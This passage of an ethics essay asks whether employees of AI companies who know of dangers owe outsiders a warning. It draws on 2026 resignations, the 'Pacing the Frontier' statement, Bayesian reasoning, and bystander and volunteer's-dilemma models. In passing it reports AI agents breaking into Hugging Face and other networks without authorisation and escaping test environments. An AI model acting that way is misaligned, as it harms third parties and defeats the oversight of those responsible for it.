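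Robinson's account of daily work is different. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes extracts from TechCrunch in which he recalled that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes. Outsiders had already heard something similar from Meyer's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024), which reported that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. Robinson's testimony is newer and comes from someone who had seen many launches, so it suggests that the haste had lasted.

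Robinson's most specific statement is that he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely" or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. An outsider could have looked for such people in employees' public career histories, but probably with less confidence in the result. Robinson may never have met the right people. Still, OpenAI could easily refute him by naming a few. The spokesperson's reply that Bot Mutiny quotes lists stronger security, more work with outside evaluators and better monitoring, but doesn't mention staffing.

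Some evidence also favors OpenAI. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company shelved a launch of its Astra model in the week of the essay because the model had failed internal safety tests. A company that always put the schedule first would not have done that. Robinson admitted hiring a public relations firm, which shows that he wanted to be heard but has little bearing on whether he was right. TechCrunch did not report any link between his exit and OpenAI's reported dismissal of three safety researchers around the same time.

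### When an opinion counts as evidence

An opinion is evidence of a danger if the person would be more likely to express it when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose 60 of every 100 people in a certain job would warn about a dangerous model, and 20 would warn about a safe one. A warning from one of them is then three times as likely if the danger is real. If 60 would warn in both cases, perhaps because anxious people choose the job, a warning is not evidence of danger, even if the speaker is honest.

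Inside access makes a person's opinion more useful because the opinion can reflect facts that listeners lack, but only on the subject of those facts. Coxon's work on training gave him a good view of how fast models were improving, but a much poorer view of whether governments could agree to slow down.

Insiders are also easier to trust when they speak against their own interest. American courts sometimes accept second-hand statements that went strongly against the speaker's interest, on the theory that a reasonable person would make them only if he believed them. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so, as he told Axios, he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept his shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of irresponsibility. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not make his forecast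 any more accurate.

Miles Brundage led a team at OpenAI on preparing for very advanced AI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that warnings about AI "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry", and he hoped that people would listen more to someone outside it. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. According to Meyer, Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

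The suspicion that insiders' warnings are marketing was strong in September 2026 because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing". The marketing charge fits some of his sentences better than others. Telling investors that AI will soon be enormously powerful might raise the price of an AI company. Telling them that the company has no plan to control it seems unlikely to, unless the aim is, as some critics believe, to invite regulation that would protect the biggest companies. Robinson's complaint about OpenAI's culture is even less likely to be marketing.

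Selection, as well as money, distorts insiders' views. People who think AI will fizzle out rarely spend their careers building it, so the staff of AI companies probably expect more from the technology than equally clever people elsewhere. Selection also works in the other direction, because people who find the work indefensible refuse to join or, like Coxon, leave. Insiders also have a mixed record as forecasters. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Three years later, that had not happened.

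Agreement among staff can also mislead. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a belief that comes to seem more plausible because people keep repeating it. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, and a post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, reached about a million in 48 hours. Coxon's larger audience is no reason to think him more reliable than the other two.

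Some of these statements are also too vague to assess. Axios took the September warnings seriously but conceded that they were "impossible to validate or appraise". Two years earlier, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* had criticised the signatories of the Right to Warn letter for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. Companies' reassurances should be treated the same way when they come without evidence. In a letter, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, objected to Anthropic's claim that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented its models' three unauthorised break-ins. He wrote that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate the claim while the company withheld the logs.

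### Hubinger's 10% and the surveys

Surveys of researchers offer a rough check on whether insiders are unusually pessimistic. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The median answer was 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Nolan calls the 10% figure close to Hubinger's. AI Impacts asked again in late 2023 and got the same medians from 2,778 respondents. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

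Both surveys predate the AI agents that alarmed people in 2026, but they show that a 10% estimate was common among researchers, many of them outside the leading companies, years before Hubinger gave his.

However, Hubinger's figure is more pessimistic than the comparison suggests, because he gave it for a single decade and for the death of all humans. The survey questions behind the medians set no deadline and also counted permanent and severe loss of human power. If a respondent who answered 10% spread that risk evenly over 50 years, only 2% would fall in the next ten, a fifth of Hubinger's minimum. The difference could come from what he had seen at Anthropic, from the kind of person who works there, or from publicly visible progress since 2023. A new survey that asked company staff and academics the same question with the same deadline would help separate these explanations.

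The numbers may also be less precise than they look. Axios notes that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who means "I can't rule this out" and someone who has done a detailed calculation may both say 10%.

### Three witnesses and one test

Suppose a hospital's head of security thinks there is a 5% chance that the hypothetical evaluator's model could help someone break into the hospital's network. The evaluator tells him she believes it could, but doesn't show him her result. He judges that she would be three times as likely to tell him this if it were true than if it were false.

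Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is easiest to apply using odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Her word triples the odds to 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14%. Each further witness triples the odds again, but only if that witness's evidence is independent of hers.

| What he hears | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 19 | 5% |
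| The evaluator | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Two independent witnesses | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| Three independent witnesses | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| Three witnesses who saw the same test | 3 to 19 | 14% |

If two of her 40 colleagues say the same thing because they read the same test result, his estimate should stay at 14%. A fault in the test would mislead all three, so their agreement shows only that they read the result in the same way. In practice, colleagues usually add a little evidence. If each of the two had checked some of her work, and each check multiplied the odds by 1.2, the odds would rise to 4.32 to 19, or about 19%.

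If he mistook the three for independent witnesses, his estimate would be more than four times too high. He should ask what each of them saw. Without revealing any scores, they could usually tell him whether they relied on the same test or three different ones.

Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton all worked at Anthropic. They had probably read many of the same internal documents, and the other three were responding to Coxon, so it would be a mistake to adjust the odds of extinction separately for each of their opinions. A person who had already taken account of Hinton's and Amodei's estimates should adjust the odds even less, because those estimates rest on much of the same evidence. Robinson worked at OpenAI and is more independent of them, but his evidence was mostly about how the company was run.

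### Whether insiders owe the public their beliefs

Coxon urged researchers still at the companies to consider calling for different conditions. Some people would go further and say that insiders owe the public their honest beliefs about AI even when they know no secret facts.

The September panic gives this view some support. According to Axios, it broke out after millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction. Hinton had been open about his fears since 2023, but most people hadn't noticed. Hubinger's reply made the warning far more explosive, partly because he worked for the company and had responsibility for the problem. If a duty to warn depends on what endangered people actually realise, as the moral idea behind product law suggests, a belief that is public but unnoticed may still be worth repeating.

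The obvious reply is that plenty of informed opinion is already public. In January 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, called the race between AI companies a risky gamble (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading companies signed a statement asking for tools to slow AI development. Anyone can easily find out what experts fear. Another employee with the same fears and no new facts has nothing privileged to offer, so premise (3) of the argument for a duty fails.

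That reply seems right about general forecasts. An employee also can't count on being noticed. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's message spread further than Sharma's mainly because of its timing, since the public had turned against data centres in the months between. A duty to publish one's fears would require people to risk their careers for an audience whose size depends largely on luck. Journalists and academics can also repeat a warning that is already public, and they have less to lose.

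If insiders owe the public their opinions, an engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated owes hers as much as Coxon owed his. Resignations give the public a sample made up almost entirely of alarmed insiders, while company press offices tend to give the opposite impression. An anonymous survey of all staff, with the answers broken down by seniority, would be far more informative than either and would test Marks's claim directly. Employees need no excuse for declining to resign in protest, but refusing to answer such a survey honestly would be harder to justify, since it would take only a few minutes.

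Even when opinions about the risk are plentiful, an insider's account adds evidence if the belief it reveals is itself a fact about the company. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is one example, since outside experts could not have supplied it. Another would be a company whose leaders call the risk small in public and large in private, as Coxon's account of private fears might suggest in a milder form. Ordinary honesty would require those leaders to stop misleading people. Employees who had heard them would have inside knowledge, though they would also have to consider that their colleagues had spoken in confidence.

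The evaluator probably has views on whether AI will end humanity, but thousands of other researchers have views worth about as much, and she does no wrong by keeping hers to herself. Her judgement of the test she ran on 1 March is worth much more to the hospital, because at most 40 other people could judge that test.

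## Counting the others who know, and what their number changes

Each of the evaluator's 40 colleagues could give the hospital the same warning she could. Whether any duty to warn therefore belongs mostly to them depends on how many people really share the knowledge and on what a shared duty requires of each person.

### Who has access

The size of a company's staff sets an upper limit on how many insiders know a given fact. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, took headcounts from LinkedIn on 28 July 2026 and found 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The figures are rough, because LinkedIn counts anyone who names the company as an employer. They also go out of date quickly. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) relayed a report in March that OpenAI wanted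 to nearly double its staff by the end of the year.

Only a small fraction of these people know any particular secret. In the invented company, 41 of 3,000 employees, or 1.4%, know the test result. The same share would be about 76 people at Anthropic and 143 at OpenAI. People whose job is to judge such results may also be scarce. In the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

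A company can also limit access after an incident. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes OpenAI as saying it deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in and restricted researchers' access to it. That keeps more staff from studying the model, but those who had already used it still know what they saw.

Some outsiders know too, such as METR's reviewers, who read material that Anthropic had kept out of its public risk report. Such evaluators work under negotiated contracts. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, some of these contracts expose Anthropic to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims, so the company takes a financial risk by having outsiders test its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the same filing to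 mean that Anthropic accepts evaluators who work inside the company.

Government testers may learn of a model's abilities shortly before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. If the evaluator's company allowed the full 30 days, officials would get the model on 2 May, 62 days after her test. That is too late for network defenders, who would need the result by 17 April. But officials have powers that the evaluator lacks. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks this summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities similar. Nolan also describes the government's approach as having few rules and little transparency, so outsiders can't easily tell how many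 officials see a model or what they do with the results.

Auditors should soon join the people who know about unreleased systems. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Its voluntary commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

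Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have promised to hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, so the auditors may start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against. Until they start, the promise does not increase the number of people who know.

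In the evaluator's case, 41 employees know in March, and a few outside evaluators may know too. Some officials might know from 2 May, and the public will know on 1 June. For the first two months, almost everyone who could give a warning works for the company.

### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of AI companies can also speak together, as more than a thousand did in July 2026. A week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, they published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this was not guaranteed. They said the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Society might need the option to take more time, they wrote, but competition discouraged any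 company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone down together.

The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The list began with 1,134 names on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). It had 1,224 the next day, by Mowshowitz's count, and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Several signatories run the companies or their research, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

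Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Most employees did not sign. Trask compared the number of signatures with his LinkedIn headcounts on the evening of 28 July:

| Company | Share of staff who had signed | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
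| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 |

The true share at DeepMind is probably lower, because the 199 seem to include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and points out that far more than 4% of the best-known names signed. Many employees may not have heard of the statement before it came out, so a missing signature doesn't show that somebody disagreed.

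The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. In June 2024, all four Right to Warn signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Two years later, about three-quarters of the people on a much longer list gave theirs. Signing was much safer when the chief executive had also signed the statement or the company had helped write it.

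### Whether signing was enough

Some signatories had no relevant secret to share and were giving their opinion. The list includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, who may know very little about unreleased models.

When researchers who feared that automated AI research would get out of control signed the statement, they showed outsiders how many employees of rival companies shared the fear, and that the companies' chief scientists would say so under their own names. The fear itself was already public. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. People who worry privately can't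 easily organise until they know that others worry too.

However, signing the statement did not disclose any specific danger a signatory knew about. The statement contains no test results, model names or descriptions of incidents. Some people at OpenAI must have known things about the Hugging Face attack in late July that the public learned only on 26 August, and the statement included none of them. The hospital's head of security could not learn from it whether an unreleased model could break into his network. If the evaluator had signed, she would not have disclosed anything she knew by doing so.

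Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, also criticised how mildly the signatories described the general danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, its engineers would not open their joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" would make readers think of models escaping from test environments, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was the right choice because a blunter text would have had fewer and less important signatories.

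Both points seem correct, and together they show a limit of joint statements. The more people must agree on a text, the less they can say in it. That is acceptable when asking a government to start preparing, but it is a poor way to warn people, because they need to understand what the danger is and whether it threatens them.

The companies' endorsement is useful because it shows that executives who can act on a danger have acknowledged it. But employees take little risk in signing something their employer supports, so their signatures are weaker evidence of strong conviction than a resignation would be. Limits that bind every company might also suit the companies that are ahead. And the 1,324 signatories amount to far fewer than 1,324 independent witnesses.

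Signing therefore fulfilled, at most, a duty to share a general belief. Jacob Coxon, who signed on the first day, evidently had more to say, since he resigned six weeks later and made his much blunter accusations.

### Three views of a shared duty

Suppose somebody ought to warn the hospital about the evaluator's model, and any one of the 41 could do it. Philosophers have given at least three answers to the question of what each of them owes.

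One answer is that the people who know share the duty to warn. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy argued that people share the duty to help others as a joint project. On his view, each person must sacrifice only as much as she would have to if everyone did their part, even when others do less. He was mainly concerned with large, continuing problems such as poverty, where a fair share is easy to imagine as a sum of money.

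The 41 people who know can't each give part of a warning, but they could share its cost. If speaking out would cost one person $410,000 in lost pay and legal fees, the 41 could agree to contribute $10,000 each. If the other 40 refuse, the evaluator's share under Murphy's principle is still $10,000, so she need not bear the other $400,000, even if people will get hurt.

Murphy's principle seems wrong in an emergency. If two adults see two children drowning and one adult walks away, it would be wrong for the other to save one child and go home because he has done his half. The principle is more plausible when applied to sacrifice than to rescue. It explains why colleagues who let the evaluator take the risk for them would owe her money, legal help or at least public support afterwards.

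A different answer is that each person who knows bears the whole duty until somebody performs it. Islamic law has a long-established version of this idea, called *fard kifaya*, or communal obligation. If enough members of a community perform a funeral prayer, for example, everyone else is excused, but if nobody does, all who could have done it are at fault. By this reasoning, 41 silent people at the evaluator's company would each be fully to blame, even though 40 others also stayed silent.

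This assigns blame correctly, but it doesn't help the people who know decide who should go first. It can also lead to mistakes when people can't see whether anyone has acted. If a colleague has already reported the result to a regulator in confidence, the evaluator may not find out, and might take a serious personal risk to give a warning that is no longer needed.

On a third view, the duty falls on whoever is best placed to perform it. The political philosopher David Miller, in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), discusses a "capacity principle", which gives the task of putting something right to those most able to do it. On a beach, that would usually be the strongest swimmer. The evaluator can explain her test better than anyone, but the head of safety can easily get a meeting with the chief executive and can probably speak with less risk of being fired. A colleague with savings and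 no visa concerns might also be better placed than one who would have to leave the country if dismissed.

This view has a problem when the strongest swimmer doesn't go in. The next strongest must then go in, so she had a conditional duty all along. The most reasonable position combines the two. Every knower has the whole duty, but the best placed person should act first, and the others should find out whether that person has. The evaluator may wait a while for her head of safety to act, but she can't assume that someone more senior has dealt with it.

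### Many hands and joint harms

So far the 41 have all known the same thing, but in large organisations people often know different things and nobody knows all of them. In a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty "the problem of many hands". Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. People are tempted to blame whoever is at the top, who may have known little, or the organisation as a whole, which lets every individual avoid blame. Thompson argued for judging each official by his own contribution and what he could have known. He was also wary of the excuse that somebody else would have done the same anyway.

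Events at OpenAI between May and July fit Thompson's description quite well. Different teams saw different warning signs, and each had only part of the evidence that the agents were out of control. In such a case, adding people doesn't add potential warners, because each new person may hold only another fragment. An employee with a fragment usually lacks good evidence of a serious danger, which the argument for a duty to warn requires. She can reasonably be expected instead to pass the fragment to someone who is collecting them.

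Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains several cases that help with the 41 who do share one fact. In one, rising water threatens 100 miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them all. You could be the fourth, but if you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place and you could save ten other people on your own. If you credit yourself with a quarter of the miners, you will think joining saves 25 lives and is better than saving ten. Parfit pointed out that this is a mistake, because the miners will live either way, so you should save the ten.

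So if the evaluator knows that her head of safety is about to warn the hospital, she gains nothing by adding her name, and may do more good by working on the model's safeguards. But she has to know it, because if the fifth person only might turn up, leaving the platform risks 100 lives.

Parfit also considered harms that people cause together although no single act makes a difference. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither can say his act was harmless on the grounds that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

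If one warning would be enough, the 41 who stayed silent are at fault even without this principle, because any one of them could have prevented the harm by speaking. The principle matters if the hospital would not believe fewer than three witnesses. Each of the 41 can then truthfully say that speaking alone would have achieved nothing, yet together they let the harm happen. In that situation the evaluator's duty may be to ask two colleagues to come with her, which is a much smaller sacrifice than going alone.

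### What bystanders do

Psychologists have studied whether people help less when others could help too. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané put university students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom, supposedly about the problems of college life. One speaker described feeling unwell, began to choke and stammer, and asked for help. Each session had only one real participant, who heard recorded voices and believed that up to four other students could also hear the seizure.

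Of the participants who thought that they alone could hear the seizure, 85% went for help before it ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were. The average time to respond rose from 52 seconds in the first group to 166 in the last. Participants who had not reported the seizure did not seem indifferent. Many were trembling and asked whether the victim was all right.

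A victim can be likely to get help from a group even when each member is unlikely to give it. If five people each had a 31% chance of helping, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would help would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%.

| People who could help | Chance that each one helps | Chance that at least one helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Larger groups made each person much less likely to act, but by this calculation left the victim neither better nor worse off. That is disappointing, because five people who behaved as they would alone would almost certainly have helped him.

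In another experiment from the same year, Latané and Darley let participants see one another, and the results were worse. They pumped smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone, and had acted independently, somebody would have done so in 98% of the groups. When the other two people in the room were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of the students reported it. The students apparently took one another's calm as a sign that the smoke wasn't serious.

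Later work has weakened the popular story about bystanders. The research began with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which 38 neighbours supposedly watched without helping. Rachel Manning, Mark Levine and Alan Collins (2007) found no evidence that 38 people had watched, or that they had all done nothing. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and confirmed that people help less when others are present, but the effect was moderate, and smaller in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and someone was more likely to do so when more people were there.

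The street cases are encouraging, but an alarming test result is more like smoke in a room than a street fight. It is ambiguous, it hurts nobody present, and colleagues have time to watch one another's reactions. If 41 people see that a model has broken into 30 of 50 test networks and all of them keep working, each has some reason to think the situation is under control. The evaluator should give her colleagues' apparent calm very little weight until she has asked a few of them what they think, which is easier for her than it was for Darley and Latané's students.

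### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed in his 1985 article *Volunteer's Dilemma* that people may stay silent even when they all understand the danger and want somebody to speak. In his game, any one of n people can prevent a loss by volunteering. A volunteer loses K. If nobody volunteers, each person loses U, which is larger than K. Each person would therefore rather volunteer than have nobody do it, but would most like somebody else to do it.

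This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios used to explain why no AI company will slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, whereas a potential volunteer is better off acting if nobody else will.

Suppose the knowers can't consult each other, and each stays silent with the same probability, q. A person who speaks loses K for certain. A person who stays silent loses U only if all the other n − 1 people stay silent too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. If speaking were the cheaper choice on average, everyone would speak, and then each would be better off leaving it to the others. If silence were cheaper, nobody would speak, and then each would be better off speaking. The behaviour is stable only when the two cost the same:

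K = U × qⁿ⁻¹

so each person stays silent with probability

q = (K/U)^(1/(n−1))

and everyone stays silent with probability

qⁿ = (K/U)^(n/(n−1))

Suppose the burden of speaking is a tenth of the loss, so K/U = 0.1. The evaluator's group has 41 members, but rounding to 40 hardly changes the results.

| People who know | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
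| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 40 | 5.7% | 9.4% |

On this model, the hospital is no better off when 40 people know than when two do, because the chance that everyone stays silent rises from 1 in 100 to nearly 1 in 10. That chance keeps rising as the group grows but never quite reaches K/U, here 10%.

The burden of speaking up matters far more than the number of people who know. If that burden is half as large as the loss from silence, 40 people who know will all stay silent 49% of the time. If it is a thousandth as large, they will all stay silent less than 0.1% of the time. An internal report that takes ten minutes and carries no risk is therefore much more likely to be made than a call to a newspaper, even if everyone involved is equally concerned.

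The model makes strong assumptions. Everyone has the same K and U, knows how many others know, and decides at the same time without talking to them. One warning is always enough. U counts only losses that matter to the knower herself, so people who care more about strangers have a larger U and speak more often. Real knowers don't fit these assumptions. For instance, the head of safety has a lower K than a junior engineer on a temporary visa and may volunteer for that reason alone.

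Laboratory evidence also contradicts part of the prediction. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith (2017) had people play the game for money in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as Diekmann's model predicts, but it also became less common for nobody to volunteer, which the model predicts should become more common. The likely reason is that people don't choose perfectly consistently, so in a large group at least one person tends to volunteer even when the calculation favors staying silent. The 9.4% is therefore better read as a warning against relying on the number of others who know than as a forecast for any actual company.

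### Agreeing who will speak

Diekmann's result depends on people being unable to coordinate, but employees of the same company usually can. If the 40 agree that one of them will report what they know, that person can't leave it to anyone else. She speaks because losing K is better than losing U, and the other 39 can safely keep quiet. In the model, naming one person cuts the chance that nobody speaks from 9.4% to zero.

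People sometimes fail at the jobs they are assigned. OpenAI's on-call staff were responsible for looking into suspicious activity, and in June they advised that the hacking test need not stop. If a named person fails to report one danger in five, the chance of silence is 20%, twice the chance when reporting is left to 40 uncoordinated colleagues. The problem gets worse if the others stop paying attention because they think someone is already dealing with it. A second named person who fails as often, but independently, lowers the chance to 4%. In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson similarly recommends making particular people responsible in advance for finding and correcting an organisation's failures, so that nobody has to work out afterwards who was at fault. The auditors promised under the White House accord would have such a job, if their contracts let them report what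 they find.

A joint statement works differently, by reducing the risk to each person. A company can dismiss one engineer quietly, but Anthropic could not dismiss the 546 signatories on its staff, nearly a tenth of the company, without seriously damaging itself. It would also look foolish punishing them for a text that its own chief executive had signed. Each additional signature also makes the other signatories safer and more persuasive, so people have less reason to leave it to somebody else. The organiser can lower the risk further by keeping the names secret until enough people have signed, so that if only two of the 40 sign, their names are never revealed.

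Pacing the Frontier had the advantages of size, but a statement about one model's hacking score could have at most 41 signatories, who would have to agree on what the score meant. That is still feasible, since five names might be enough. More simply, the evaluator could ask her team, in a meeting or a message, whether anyone has reported the result outside the team and who is going to. If somebody has, she can check that the report arrived. If nobody has and nobody offers, she no longer has to guess what the other 40 people will do, so their number gives her no reason to wait.

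## Choosing what to say and whom to tell

If the evaluator's team agrees that she should be the one to speak, she still has to decide how much to reveal and to whom. She promised to keep the company's secrets, and some of what she knows would help a competitor or a criminal. In the Tarasoff case, the court let therapists break confidentiality only as far as necessary to avert the danger, which seems a sensible limit for her too. How much she needs to reveal depends on the listener, because a network engineer, a regulator and a newspaper reader need different facts to act.

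### What a warning can leave out

An insider can warn people about a kind of danger without disclosing the evidence for it. The hospital's head of security could act on a short message: a model going on sale this summer can break into networks like his, so he should install his updates and test his backups by mid-May. He doesn't need the model's score, the test files or an account of how the model got in.

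He also doesn't need anything a competitor could copy. The Right to Warn signatories accepted an exception for trade secrets, and Kronman's argument supports one for training methods, but a warning seldom has to mention how a company trained a model. The message does reveal roughly when the release will happen. Companies keep such plans secret, but leaking the date does much less harm than leaving a hospital unprepared.

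Hazardous information is harder to deal with, because its publication could itself help someone cause harm, so there are safety reasons for keeping quiet as well as for speaking. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the risk of spreading detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, from the risk of spreading a general idea. He added that merely drawing attention to something already known can be risky. The evaluator knows things of very different hazard:

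| What she could pass on | What a defender gains | What a criminal gains |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of danger and roughly when it will arrive | A reason to bring work forward | Little, since he expects better models anyway |
| The score, 30 of 50 networks | A sense of how big the jump is | A reason to steal this model rather than wait |
| The weaknesses the model used | A list of things to fix | A list of things to attack |
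| Full transcripts of the break-ins | Proof | Instructions |

Security researchers who find a software flaw routinely tell the software's maker first and publish after a fixed period. The default is 45 days at the CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports in the United States, and 90 days at Google's Project Zero. If the evaluator's model had used real, unknown flaws and the company reported them on 1 March, those periods would end on 15 April and 30 May, both before the release. This routine works because the maker can fix the flaw. But a model's general skill at hacking threatens thousands of organisations at once, and nobody can tell all of them without in effect telling the public.

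### What a bare warning loses

People have less reason to believe a warning that comes without its evidence. The hospital's head of security started at 5%, and the evaluator's word alone raised his estimate to 14%. Suppose the hospital would lose $2 million on average if she is right, and emergency work costing $500,000 would prevent the loss. The work is worth doing once the probability passes 25%, so her word alone isn't enough to justify it.

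| What he receives | How much it multiplies the odds | Probability | Worth acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5% | No |
| Her word | 3 | 14% | No |
| Her word, and an outside tester who repeated the test and agrees | 12 | 39% | Yes |
| The full evidence | 20 | 51% | Yes |

The multipliers are invented, but the pattern is probably right. An outside tester who has seen the evidence can give a warning most of the credibility the evidence would, without revealing any of it. This works only if the tester repeats the test. One who only read the company's own account, as METR's reviewers did with Anthropic's risk report, would add less.

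The cost of acting also matters. If the emergency work cost $200,000, the threshold would be 10% and her word alone would be enough. A bare warning can justify installing updates a month early, because that costs little, but shutting down a hospital's network is expensive and needs more evidence.

### The cryptography findings

In December 2026 the public received a warning of this sort about the encryption that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the frontier companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that their progress on the relevant mathematics was much faster than expected. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the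 government's AI testing body. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Faisal (2026), citing the *New York Times* in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency. As of 4 December, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the work.

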